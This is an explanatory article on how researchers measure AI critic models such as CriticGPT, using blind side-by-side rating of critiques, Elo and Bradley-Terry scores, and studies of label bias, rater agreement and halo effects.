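# Measuring critic models by blind side-by-side comparison of critiques and Elo scores

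## What a critic model is and why it is hard to measure

A critic model is an AI system that writes critiques, texts that point out faults in a piece of work such as a computer program, a summary or a scientific paper. To compare critics, researchers can have people score several critiques of the same work side by side, without telling them who wrote which. They then convert the scores into one rating per critic, usually an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. The founding case is CriticGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4-based critic for program code, presented in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). That study also rated critiques by human programmers and by programmers working with the model, so "critic" here means a model, a person or a team of both.

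A critic takes a question, which can be any user request, and an answer from a model or a person. It outputs plain text in a fixed format, with each comment following a quoted passage from the answer. In its standard setting, CriticGPT quoted about four passages per critique.

### The safe directory

McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise from a user study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer gets the file's full path and uses Python's `startswith()` to check whether it begins with `/safedir`.

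That test checks only whether the file's path begins with the eight characters `/safedir`, so the program also opens files in a neighbouring directory called `/safedir_old`. It also follows a symbolic link, an entry inside `/safedir` that points to a file elsewhere, because the link's own path begins correctly. CriticGPT quoted the line with the test, named both attacks and recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, a function that compares whole directory names, "or a more robust method".

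People let this mistake through. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, 12% of participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure solution to this exercise, compared with 29% of those without one. The assistant often supplied a check on how the path began, and one participant who asked for the restriction accepted such a check as the final answer.

Grading even a good comment like CriticGPT's takes some knowledge. The diagnosis is right, but the proposed fix, replacing `startswith()` with `commonpath()`, closes only the first hole. The second stays open because `commonpath()` also checks only the written path; the program would have to follow any links before comparing. The critique's other objections, that the program opens files only for reading and that it prints details of errors, are weaker, yet it ends with the claim that all these issues must be addressed. McAleese and colleagues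 themselves note that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues.

### Why anyone builds critics

OpenAI is interested in critics because of how it trains chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers against one another, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. This training therefore doesn't penalize mistakes that the raters miss, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) warns that mistakes get subtler, and so easier to miss, as models improve.

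Scalable oversight is the problem of giving models good feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Critics are a simple attempt to solve it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) spelled out the underlying assumption that checking a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. If that holds, a person with a critic can judge programs that they could not judge alone. But a critic that reports false bugs can also mislead that person, so counting the bugs it catches is not enough to measure its quality.

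### Two critiques of one program

McAleese and colleagues ask which of two critiques of the same buggy program is better. The first correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The second lists two minor quibbles, both true.

Simple counts favor the second critique, which has two true comments and no false ones, while the first has one of each. But the first has the only comment that matters. McAleese and colleagues call the first critique "arguably more useful", and most programmers would probably agree, but that judgment depends on how much harm the false claim does.

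A formula from OpenAI's later work on code review makes the dependence visible. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues give the value of reporting a possible bug as

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the report is right, $S$ is what a right report saves, $V$ is the cost of having someone check it, and $F$ is the damage a wrong one does. Take some made-up numbers. Catching the serious bug saves 100 minutes of later work, catching a quibble saves one minute, and checking any comment takes five. The two quibbles are then worth minus 8 minutes together: the reader would have been better off without them. The other critique is worth 90 minutes, less whatever damage the false claim does. It wins as long as the false alarm costs under 98 minutes, and loses if, say, a beginner believes the claim and spends an afternoon breaking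 code that worked.

The ranking thus depends partly on who reads the critique and why. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitivity when this kind of system runs automatic checks during training, because missing a mistake there is worse than a false alarm. When it reviews programmers' daily work, it has to keep false alarms down, or people will stop using it.

### Why an answer key does not settle it

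An obvious alternative to asking people for opinions is to mark critiques against a list of known faults. This works well for some tasks. Saunders and colleagues trained critics on several tasks, including sums of six-digit numbers. A critique of a sum names a wrong digit and gives the right one. A short program can check the critique because there are few possible faults and it can detect all of them.

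Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in ordinary software. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) comes about as close as one can. It took snapshots of 20 open-source code repositories and used as its answer key the 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten AI models then searched the same snapshots for bugs. No model's precision, the share of its reported bugs that match the key, was above 8.1%. Judged by this key alone, the models are very poor critics, because more than nine in ten of their reports count as wrong.

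A panel of AI systems checked samples of the findings that matched nothing in the key and confirmed 84% of them as real bugs. A human grader who reviewed 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it in 93% of the cases that both could decide. The key lacked these bugs because the maintainers had fixed other ones. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect finder, one that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would score only 26–47% precision against their key. They also checked 100 of the key's entries by hand and rejected 12 as mistakes.

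Marking by the key therefore treats a real but unlisted bug the same as a hallucinated one (a fault that does not exist). *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers that used planted errors as its key, acknowledges that it counts a correctly identified older defect as a false positive. Another study of code review, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), omits precision for this reason and reports only how many of the listed faults each reviewer found.

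Counting only recovered faults avoids one error, but it lets a critic raise its score by listing every suspicion it has. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, and that models which hallucinate more bugs also catch more real ones. In their two-critique case, if the answer key lists the serious bug, the first critique would get a point and the second none. A critique that listed the serious bug along with thirty false claims would get the same point as the first.

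Real products can also do well on one kind of merit and poorly on the other. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 proposed software changes, each with one known defect. It measured how often each reviewer found the defect and what share of its comments were useful. AI systems did the marking. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, but 78.0% of its comments were useful. Two other reviewers, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects, but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for the GPT-5-mini reviewer. Counting only the known defects found would miss that difference, which would matter to a programmer who had to read the comments.

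A complete and correct key would solve the problem of unlisted bugs, but it would not determine how many quibbles, or how much confusion, should outweigh finding a serious bug. Someone has to make that judgment, and McAleese and colleagues gave the job to raters, who read and scored the critiques. A key still played a smaller role. Paid contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the raters had a known bug, called the reference bug, to check the critiques against. Separate scores covered other problems, such as missing other serious bugs and making invented or trivial complaints.

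### From summaries to code

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built the closest predecessors of CriticGPT. In their main task, the critic had to find a flaw in a summary of one aspect of a text. It learned by imitating critiques that people had written. People who were shown eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, people found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

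Measuring quality was in principle easier in that setting, because each critique was supposed to make a single point and a reader marked it helpful or unhelpful. Critiques rarely combined an excellent comment with a false one. Even so, Saunders and colleagues listed the lack of ground truth as their first limitation. People who compared critiques agreed with one another only about 75% of the time, and a misleading critique of a good summary might look just like a good critique of a poor one. The researchers also asked people to rank the helpful critiques but did not use the rankings.

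Soon after, *Shepherd* (2023) directly compared a small critic model of the same name with other critics in pairs, once with human raters and once with GPT-4 as the judge. Shepherd did slightly better than ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged and equally well when humans did, so the choice of judge made a small difference.

McAleese and colleagues published the CriticGPT study in June 2024. They replaced imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, used larger models, and moved from summaries to the code that ChatGPT writes for its users. Each critique now contained several comments, some good and some bad, so a single yes-or-no judgment captured little. Raters instead compared whole critiques, and they preferred CriticGPT's to human-written ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

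Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. The code reviewer they built afterwards can search a whole repository and run programs, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Critic models are also used in science. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of systems that write or assist with reviews of research papers. Methods for evaluating these systems include human judgment, comparison with reference reviews, and scoring by other AI models.

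### From a rater's scores to an Elo score

In the CriticGPT procedure, a rater sees four critiques of the same program without knowing which critic wrote each one. The rater scores each critique from 1 to 7 on several attributes, and the critiques are then compared in pairs on each attribute. The higher score wins, so a critique with a 2 for comprehensiveness beats one with a 1, even if both are poor. One critic's preference rate over another is the share of these comparisons it wins across many tasks, with a tie counting as half. The researchers then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each critic a single strength and makes its chance of beating another critic depend only on the difference between their strengths. On the scale used in chess, these strengths are Elo scores, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Finally, the researchers recalculate the scores on many random resamples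 of the data to get a bootstrap interval for each one, which shows how much it might have changed with a different draw of comparisons.

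## The comparison task and what blinding does

The raters in the CriticGPT study were OpenAI contract programmers who reported a median of five years' experience in Python. Their comparison task started with a user's request, the program ChatGPT wrote in response, and a description of the reference bug by the person who inserted it or first noticed it.

The rater then sees four unsigned critiques of the program at once. For each critique, the rater answers six questions on the seven-point scale, such as whether it points out the reference bug and whether it reports a bug that doesn't exist. Five of the questions are about the critique itself, and the last is about how good it is "relative to the others", with 1 for the worst critique and 7 for the best.

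The rater also writes a rationale for the scores, which usually shows whether a low score came from sound judgment or from a misreading of the program. More experienced checkers reviewed a random sample of tasks, 14% of them for the median rater, but McAleese and colleagues do not report how often the checkers found something wrong.

### Raters who score their own work

OpenAI collected most of its training data with a different version of the task. The rater first inserted a bug into the program and described it as if they had caught it in code review. This description, the "gold critique", became one of the four critiques, and models wrote the other three.

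Hiding the names doesn't blind raters to their own critiques, because people recognise a text they have just written. McAleese and colleagues found that raters typically scored their own critiques higher than other people later did, though occasionally a rater scored a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than the gold one.

Such inflation probably does limited damage in training. It may lead the model that learns to predict the raters' scores to favor critiques like the gold ones, which are short and stick to the known bug. In a comparison between models and people, it would directly raise the human score, so OpenAI made sure that no rater in the evaluation scored their own critiques.

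### What a label does to a rating

Blinding keeps a rater's opinion of a source out of the score. Several experiments have measured how much this matters by showing people the same texts with true labels, false labels or none.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus ride in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write versions of thirty of these and asked 556 people which text in a pair better matched the named style. Some participants saw no labels, some saw true labels, and others saw swapped labels, with GPT-4's text under Queneau's name. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, used the same three conditions with crowd workers, who compared rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive essays.

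The table gives the share $p$ of choices that went to the AI's text. The number in brackets is the equivalent Elo lead, $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Texts and raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles, people (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% (+37) | 47.8% (−15) | 61.5% (+81) |
| Literary styles, 13 AI judges (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% (−4) | 29.8% (−149) | 64.1% (+101) |
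| Rephrased paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% (+8) | 35.2% (−106) | 68.4% (+134) |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% (+35) | 39.2% (−76) | 76.5% (+205) |
| Persuasive essays (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% (+8) | 36.3% (−98) | 68.4% (+134) |

Within each row, the texts stay the same and only the labels change. True labels lowered the AI text's score by about 50 Elo points among Haverals and Martin's human readers and by more than 100 among the crowd workers. CriticGPT's 63% preference rate over human critics on naturally occurring bugs is a lead of only about 90 Elo points. Without blinding, a bias of this size could have halved or erased that lead.

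The effect on code critiques would probably have been smaller. Style and readability are largely matters of taste, while a rater who has a description of the bug can check whether a critique identifies it, which is the most important thing a critique should do. But labels also affect how people judge feedback, which is closer to critique. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Mertens and others that attached random labels to feedback written by AI. Of the teachers who read it, 73% preferred the message with a teacher's label.

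Labels might also have lowered the ratings of critiques that programmers wrote with CriticGPT's help. According to *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers often thought less of essays and stories once they knew that the writer had used AI. Learning that a writer had worked alone made no significant difference.

Some evaluations of AI paper reviewers are not blinded. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists then said which AI reviewers matched or exceeded the best human reviewer, so they had to know which reviews came from AI. The questionnaire in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), used at the AI conference AAAI, asked whether a review raised points "that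 the human-written reviews omitted".

In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of their verdicts. If the scientists shared the prejudice against AI shown in the table, a blind test would have given a higher figure, but we can't tell from the data whether they did.

### What gives the source away

A blind rater can still guess who or what wrote a text, though ordinary readers are often bad at it. When Zhu and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the human text, they chose wrongly half the time for paragraphs and essays, and 43% of the time for summaries. Jacobsen and colleagues gave 273 trainee teachers one feedback message each and asked whether an AI model, an expert or a fellow student had written it. The trainees were right for 36% of the AI messages, 40% of the experts' and 46% of the students', where guessing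 would give 33%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of such tests, includes one by Franke (2025) in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

Specialists who see many texts together can do better. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, gave four senior researchers 32 one-page research plans, eight by people and 24 by AI models. All the writers followed the same template and word limit, ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans, and the layout was uniform. The four researchers still recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, though the least accurate was right only 59% of the time.

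The reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", gave round-number timelines or cited nothing. They took author-year references and odd jargon such as "donuts" as signs that a person wrote the plan. One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly sorted all 32 plans as human or AI, so hiding names may do little to blind an AI judge.

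CriticGPT's raters were probably closer to these specialists than to the crowd workers. Data collection ran for several months, and people in the same pool used critics to test whether the bugs they had inserted were hard to find and to draft comments for their own critiques. Human and model critiques also differed visibly. In the training data, human critiques averaged 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model critiques collected alongside them averaged 310. Human critics working alone made fewer comments in the evaluation too.

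All three sample critiques from CriticGPT that McAleese and colleagues print end with nearly the same sentence, to the effect that these issues need to be addressed. A rater who had read a few dozen CriticGPT critiques could probably recognize them without a label. McAleese and colleagues report no test of whether raters could guess the source, so it is unknown how well the blinding worked in practice.

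The points a critique makes can also reveal who or what wrote it. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) detects AI-written paper reviews partly by using the fact that different models tend to make similar points, while people make more distinctive ones. Kim and colleagues likewise found that 21% of the criticisms they paired across two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3% across two human reviewers. If a rater sees four critiques of a program side by side, and three make much the same points while the fourth makes others, the rater can guess that a person wrote the fourth.

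Recognising the source need not distort the scores. Liu and colleagues' four reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The reviewers may have had no prejudice, or a prejudice may have happened to cancel a real difference in quality.

After adjusting for the quality of the feedback, Jacobsen and colleagues found that trainee teachers rated AI feedback 1.2 points more useful, on a ten-point scale, when they thought a fellow student had written it than when they recognised it as AI work. But the teachers were guessing who wrote the feedback, and may have guessed that a person wrote it because they liked it. Whether they acted on the feedback was related to its quality, but not detectably to their guesses about who wrote it.

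Blinding does not address the effects of length and format, which can also sway raters. For instance, a rater who never thinks about the source may still mistake a long critique for a thorough one. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that style affects preference rates and may make models look better than they are.

### Hiding the source better

Shuffling the critiques is the easiest remedy. If the human critique always came last, raters would soon learn to identify it by its position, and any tendency to favour the last text would raise the human's score. Haverals and Martin randomised both the left-right position of the two texts and the order in which each participant saw the pairs. McAleese and colleagues do not describe how they ordered the four critiques.

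Equal length is harder to arrange. Jacobsen and colleagues asked every writer for 150 to 250 words, but the students averaged 130, the experts 249 and the AI model 234. The messages that the trainee teachers attributed to experts were longer than those they attributed to AI.

It is easier to make the model match the length of people's writing, as Zhu and colleagues did. Their human essays averaged 256 words and their AI essays 231. Their AI summaries were longer than the human ones, at 44 words against 36, and summaries were the only texts whose source the crowd workers guessed noticeably better than chance.

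OpenAI could have done something similar, since one setting in the search procedure that selects CriticGPT's final critique changes the average number of passages a critique quotes from two to five. But that would test a different critic, and if CriticGPT is useful partly because it is thorough, cutting its critiques to human length removes some of what the comparison is supposed to measure.

Uniform formatting has a similar drawback. For a blind check on 15 pairs of human and AI-written papers, *LLM-REVal* (2025) deleted all figures, appendices and references, and warns that this may have made the human papers in particular seem less complete. Having a language model polish the human texts removes less, but it leaves their substance unchanged, and Duarte and colleagues' detector mistook fewer than 3.5% of human reviews polished this way for AI-written ones.

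Researchers can also leave the texts as they are and adjust the results. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question, vote for the better answer and only then learn the models' names. In August 2024, the site's team found that the ranking changed when they controlled for the length and formatting of the answers. With this method, researchers must still decide how much of the credit for a long answer is undeserved.

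It makes sense to ask raters which critic they think wrote each critique. If those who guess right show the same preferences as those who guess wrong, recognition probably did little harm. The question should come after the scoring. Liu and colleagues' human reviewers and Jacobsen and colleagues' trainee teachers guessed first, so they were thinking about authorship while they rated.

### Two critiques or four

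Showing a rater four critiques at once saves a lot of reading. Four scores on an attribute give six pairwise comparisons. Suppose a rater needs ten minutes to understand the program and its bug, and three more to read and score each critique. Scoring all four then takes 22 minutes. If a different rater handled each pair, the same six comparisons would take 96 minutes in total.

The six pairs provide less information than six separate judgments, because they all come from one person's scores for four critiques, and misreading one critique affects three of the pairs. Separate raters might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would be a sign that no single ranking fits. Pairs derived from one set of scores can't reveal this kind of contradiction, because the scores already rank the critiques.

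Raters also judge each critique relative to the others in the same task. The question about overall quality explicitly asks them to, so a mediocre critique can earn a 7 when the other three are poor. This is harmless if researchers compare scores only within a task, unless the other critiques change which of two critiques scores higher.

In the earlier pair, one critique finds a serious bug but makes one false claim, and the other lists two true quibbles. Raters shown only these two might split evenly. A third critique that finds the same bug but makes five false claims is clearly worse than the first, which looks careful by comparison, but not clearly worse than the quibbles. Adding it could produce what marketing researchers call the attraction effect, where an option that is clearly worse than only one of two others can draw choices toward that one.

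If raters of critiques behave the same way, a critic's Elo score depends partly on which other critics were in the test. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this because it assigns each critic a single fixed strength. CriticGPT's training tasks may have had a milder version of the problem. In most of them, the rater also saw a gold critique built from the reference bug, which would make a critique that missed the bug stand out.

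McAleese and colleagues do not report testing the same pairs of critiques both alone and alongside other critiques, so the size of such contrast effects in their data is unknown. Researchers can limit these effects by choosing the other critiques at random, so that any two critics are compared alongside many different others. They can also show a sample of pairs alone and check whether the preferences hold.

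### Judge Arena

Atla, a company that trained AI models to evaluate other models' answers, ran *Judge Arena*, a public website for comparing such evaluators, modelled on Chatbot Arena. A visitor entered a piece of text to evaluate and either wrote scoring instructions or used ready-made ones. Two unnamed evaluators, chosen by Atla, each returned a written critique and a score. The visitor then voted for one of them or declared a tie. One version of the site included a sample question about which of four animals is least likely to live in a rainforest, with the answer "Polar Bear".

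The site opened with 18 models, which its makers listed in a discussion thread called *Which models do you want to see on here?*. They included general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and Atla later added some built specially for evaluation. (*JudgeArena* (2026) is a separate project, in which AI judges do the voting.)

Atla called these models judges, but they acted as critics on the site, where people compared their critiques blind. The site had nothing like the reference bug or the people who checked OpenAI's tasks. Its instructions were to vote for the model that "best aligns with your judgement", so a model could win a visitor's vote by making the same mistake as the visitor. Each critique also came with a score, and a visitor could vote on the score alone.

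Atla's rules describe the updating method familiar from chess. After each vote, an evaluator's rating changes from $R$ to

$$R' = R + 32\,(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, $R_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's rating, and $E$ is the result to expect from the two ratings. When two equally rated evaluators meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An evaluator that wins from 400 points behind gains 29. Two copies of the rules give different starting ratings, 1200 and 1500, but only differences enter the formula, so the choice has no effect on the gaps between evaluators.

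Recent votes weigh more than old ones, so an evaluator that wins its last few votes will score higher than one with the same record that won its votes early. The CriticGPT study avoids this order effect by fitting all the comparisons together.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports, as a preliminary result, that an early version of Atla's own model ranked first on the site on 22 January 2025, ahead of 25 others. Visitors voted without seeing the models' names, so they could not favour Atla's on that basis. But Atla paid for and ran the site, and had trained its model to produce a critique together with a verdict, which is what the site displayed.

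Voting has closed, and Atla left the final ranking on display. The company's policy was to publish 20% of the voting data periodically, which would let outsiders check the ranking only partially.

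## Scoring each critique on separate attributes

This table shortens the six questions that CriticGPT's raters answer about each critique and keeps the labels on the scale.

| Question about the critique | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the reference bug? | definitely missed | I'm unsure | definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | I'm unsure | all problems mentioned |
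| Does it have at least one nitpick? | no | I'm unsure | yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | no | I'm unsure | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | I'm unsure | very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | the worst critique | (no label) | the best critique |

A "fake problem" is a hallucinated bug. OpenAI describes nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". McAleese and colleagues call a critique comprehensive if it identifies every clear and severe problem. When a program has several inserted bugs, raters give a separate inclusion score for each.

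High scores are good on four of the questions and bad on the two about nitpicks and fake problems, so the critique with the lower score must win on those two. The first five questions also make sense for a single critique, so researchers can report, for example, what share of a critic's critiques caught the reference bug. They can't do this with the overall question, which only compares critiques within a task.

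### When 4 means "I'm unsure"

On five of the questions, the middle of the scale means the rater is unsure, so the scores mix how much a critique has some quality with how confident the rater is about it.

McAleese and colleagues print a sample critique that shows the difficulty. The task is to write two Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key. CriticGPT's critique of a programmer's answer contains two main objections. The first is that the program imports its encryption library as `Crypto`. According to the critique, the library's preferred name is `Cryptodome`, and `Crypto` could clash with an older, insecure library. The second is that the program discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the receiver check that nobody has altered the message.

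McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. The objection about the tag is sound. The one about the name is only half right, because the clash can happen, but `Crypto` is the library's normal name and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separately installed edition. A rater who knows this might answer the "fake problem" question with a 4 or 5, because the claim is partly false. A rater who has never used the library might also give a 4, because they can't tell whether the claim is true. The program also crashes when it gets an ordinary Python string, because the library accepts only bytes, and CriticGPT didn't mention this. A rater who didn't run the program could easily miss the omission and score the critique as comprehensive.

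For the yes-or-no questions, one can read the scale as a rough probability, with 4 as even odds. That makes the ordering sensible, but any difference in score counts as a full win. If a critique makes an obscure claim that the rater can't check, it gets a 4 for fake problems and loses to a critique with a 1, just as it would if the claim were plainly false. The "I'm unsure" label on 4 makes least sense for concision, where a rater has to choose it for a critique that is neither wordy nor terse.

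The words "at least one" also mean that a critique with one hallucinated bug and a critique with six both deserve a 7, although the second wastes far more of a programmer's time.

### Recall and precision

McAleese and colleagues compare the attributes to recall and precision, two standard measures for any system that searches for things. If a critique reports $T$ real bugs and $F$ false ones, and misses $M$ real ones, then

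$$\text{recall} = \frac{T}{T+M}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{T}{T+F}.$$

Recall is the share of the real bugs the critique found, and precision is the share of the problems it reports that are real. Critique-bug inclusion is recall for a single bug. Comprehensiveness is closer to recall for all the serious bugs, or at least those the rater knows about. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems relate to precision. The overall score has to combine all of these attributes, and OpenAI told raters to favor critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoid nitpicks.

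A longer critique tends to gain on the recall questions and lose on the precision ones, for a simple reason. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of hitting the reference bug and a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. For a critique with $n$ comments,

$$P(\text{bug included}) = 1 - 0.8^n, \qquad P(\text{at least one fake problem}) = 1 - 0.9^n.$$

These chances are 36% and 19% for a critique with two comments, and 67% and 41% for one with five. The longer critique looks worse on hallucinated bugs even though 90% of the comments are free of invention in both cases. So this attribute penalizes length itself, while precision would fall only if the extra comments were worse than the earlier ones. They probably are, since a critic that has already reported the obvious bugs has to turn to weaker suspicions. To separate the two effects, raters would have to mark every comment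 as true or false.

McAleese and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in their data, so a critic's Elo score on a single attribute depends partly on how long its critiques are.

### How contractors make reference bugs

Contractors inserted most of the reference bugs, a procedure McAleese and colleagues call tampering. To make sure a bug is subtle, the contractor runs a critic on the altered program three times and checks that the critic misses the bug at least once.

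This test mainly removes easy bugs. If a critic catches a bug with probability $c$ on each try, the bug passes the test with probability $1 - c^3$. A bug the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing, while one it catches 90% of the time has only a 27% chance. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for the researchers and the models to find.

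OpenAI replaced the critic used in the test twice during data collection, so contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many against an early CriticGPT. The test puts the model it uses at a disadvantage, because contractors keep the bugs that model missed. The effect on a comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT depends on which model contractors used to test the bugs in the evaluation.

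Inserting bugs is a lot of work, but many unmodified programs contain no serious bug, so a model learns little from critiques of them. Raters also struggle to verify obscure claims and to notice what a critique has left out, and a known bug gives them at least one thing to check.

McAleese and colleagues evaluated critics on two sets of programs. Human Inserted Bugs is a held-out part of the tampering data. Human Detected Bugs consists of programs from ChatGPT's ordinary training data for which a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear fault. The detected bugs are more natural, since a model made them by accident, but they are easier to find. Human critics wrote comprehensive critiques of these programs more often than they did for programs with inserted bugs, and the inserted bugs got higher severity ratings.

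Results on one set don't necessarily hold on the other. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without its search procedure did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Neither set contains naturally occurring model mistakes that people overlooked. Critics are most needed for those mistakes, but someone has to notice a bug before they can write a reference description of it.

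### How often raters agree

When several raters score the same critique, they agree most about whether it caught the reference bug. They agree less about whether it is comprehensive, contains a nitpick or reports a fake problem. McAleese and colleagues measured this on inserted bugs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. They published the values only as unlabelled bars on a chart, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

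*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a similar pattern and gives numbers. Crowd workers marked errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. Their agreement, measured with a different coefficient that also has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 on whether a model had refused the request and 0.64 on whether its text contained a factual error. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, just as checking a critique against a written description of a bug is much easier than searching a program for severe problems that the critique missed.

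McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on overall quality by taking pairs of critiques that two raters had both scored and counting how often the raters preferred the same one. Agreement was low on ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data, for which raters had no reference bug. It was clearly higher on programs with inserted bugs, for which raters had a description of the bug. The description probably helps, but the programs differ too. Inserted bugs tend to be severe, and raters can more easily agree that a critique is better when it catches something severe. Giving the description to only some of the raters of the same critiques would isolate its effect.

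They also settled ties at random, which pulls the agreement rate toward 50%. The size of this effect is easier to see in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), a study that asked authors, reviewers and others to rate reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Leaving out ties, two evaluators disagreed about which of two reviews was better roughly 30% of the time. Since 29% of the overall scores compared were tied, settling ties at random would cut the agreement rate from about 70% to between 60% and 65%.

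Raters can also agree on every attribute and still disagree overall, because they weigh the attributes differently. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the rule that best predicts an evaluator's overall score from their scores for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The overall scores differed from the rule's predictions by about 0.45 points on average, on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference is carelessness, but some is probably real disagreement about what makes a good review.

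Low agreement also matters for training. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified programs, the critics did much worse on both bug sets in an automated version of the evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge. They suspect the model that predicts raters' scores learned less from such inconsistent data.

However, high agreement does not guarantee accuracy. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of research on how nurses are assessed, describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed with one another but were too lenient and let general impressions affect their scores.

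### The halo effect

A rater's overall impression of a critique may influence the score they give it on each attribute. This is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. For instance, a rater who sees that a critique caught the reference bug may trust its other comments and overlook a hallucinated one. If this happens often, the six scores contain much less information than they seem to.

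To check whether their crowd workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Their marks for repetition and refusal didn't change.

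The halo thus appeared on errors that take effort to check, not on obvious ones. If raters of critiques behave similarly, the halo is more likely to distort their scores for hallucinated bugs than their scores for the reference bug. Confident writing adds to the risk. Hosking and colleagues compared the crowd workers' marks with their own careful checks and found that the workers missed more factual errors when a text sounded assertive. CriticGPT sounds assertive because it tends to end its critiques by insisting that every issue needs fixing.

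Goldberg and colleagues tested critiques more directly, in a randomised trial with 458 evaluators. They padded ten paper reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any content, for example by repeating the summary or copying the paper's abstract. Each evaluator rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The table shows the average gain from padding and the chance that a padded review outscores the original, with ties counting as half. The Elo column gives that chance as an Elo lead.

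| Score | Average gain | Chance of a higher score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% | 100 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.83 | 71% | 156 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.37 | 60% | 70 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.31 | 59% | 63 |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | 0.25 | 57% | 49 |

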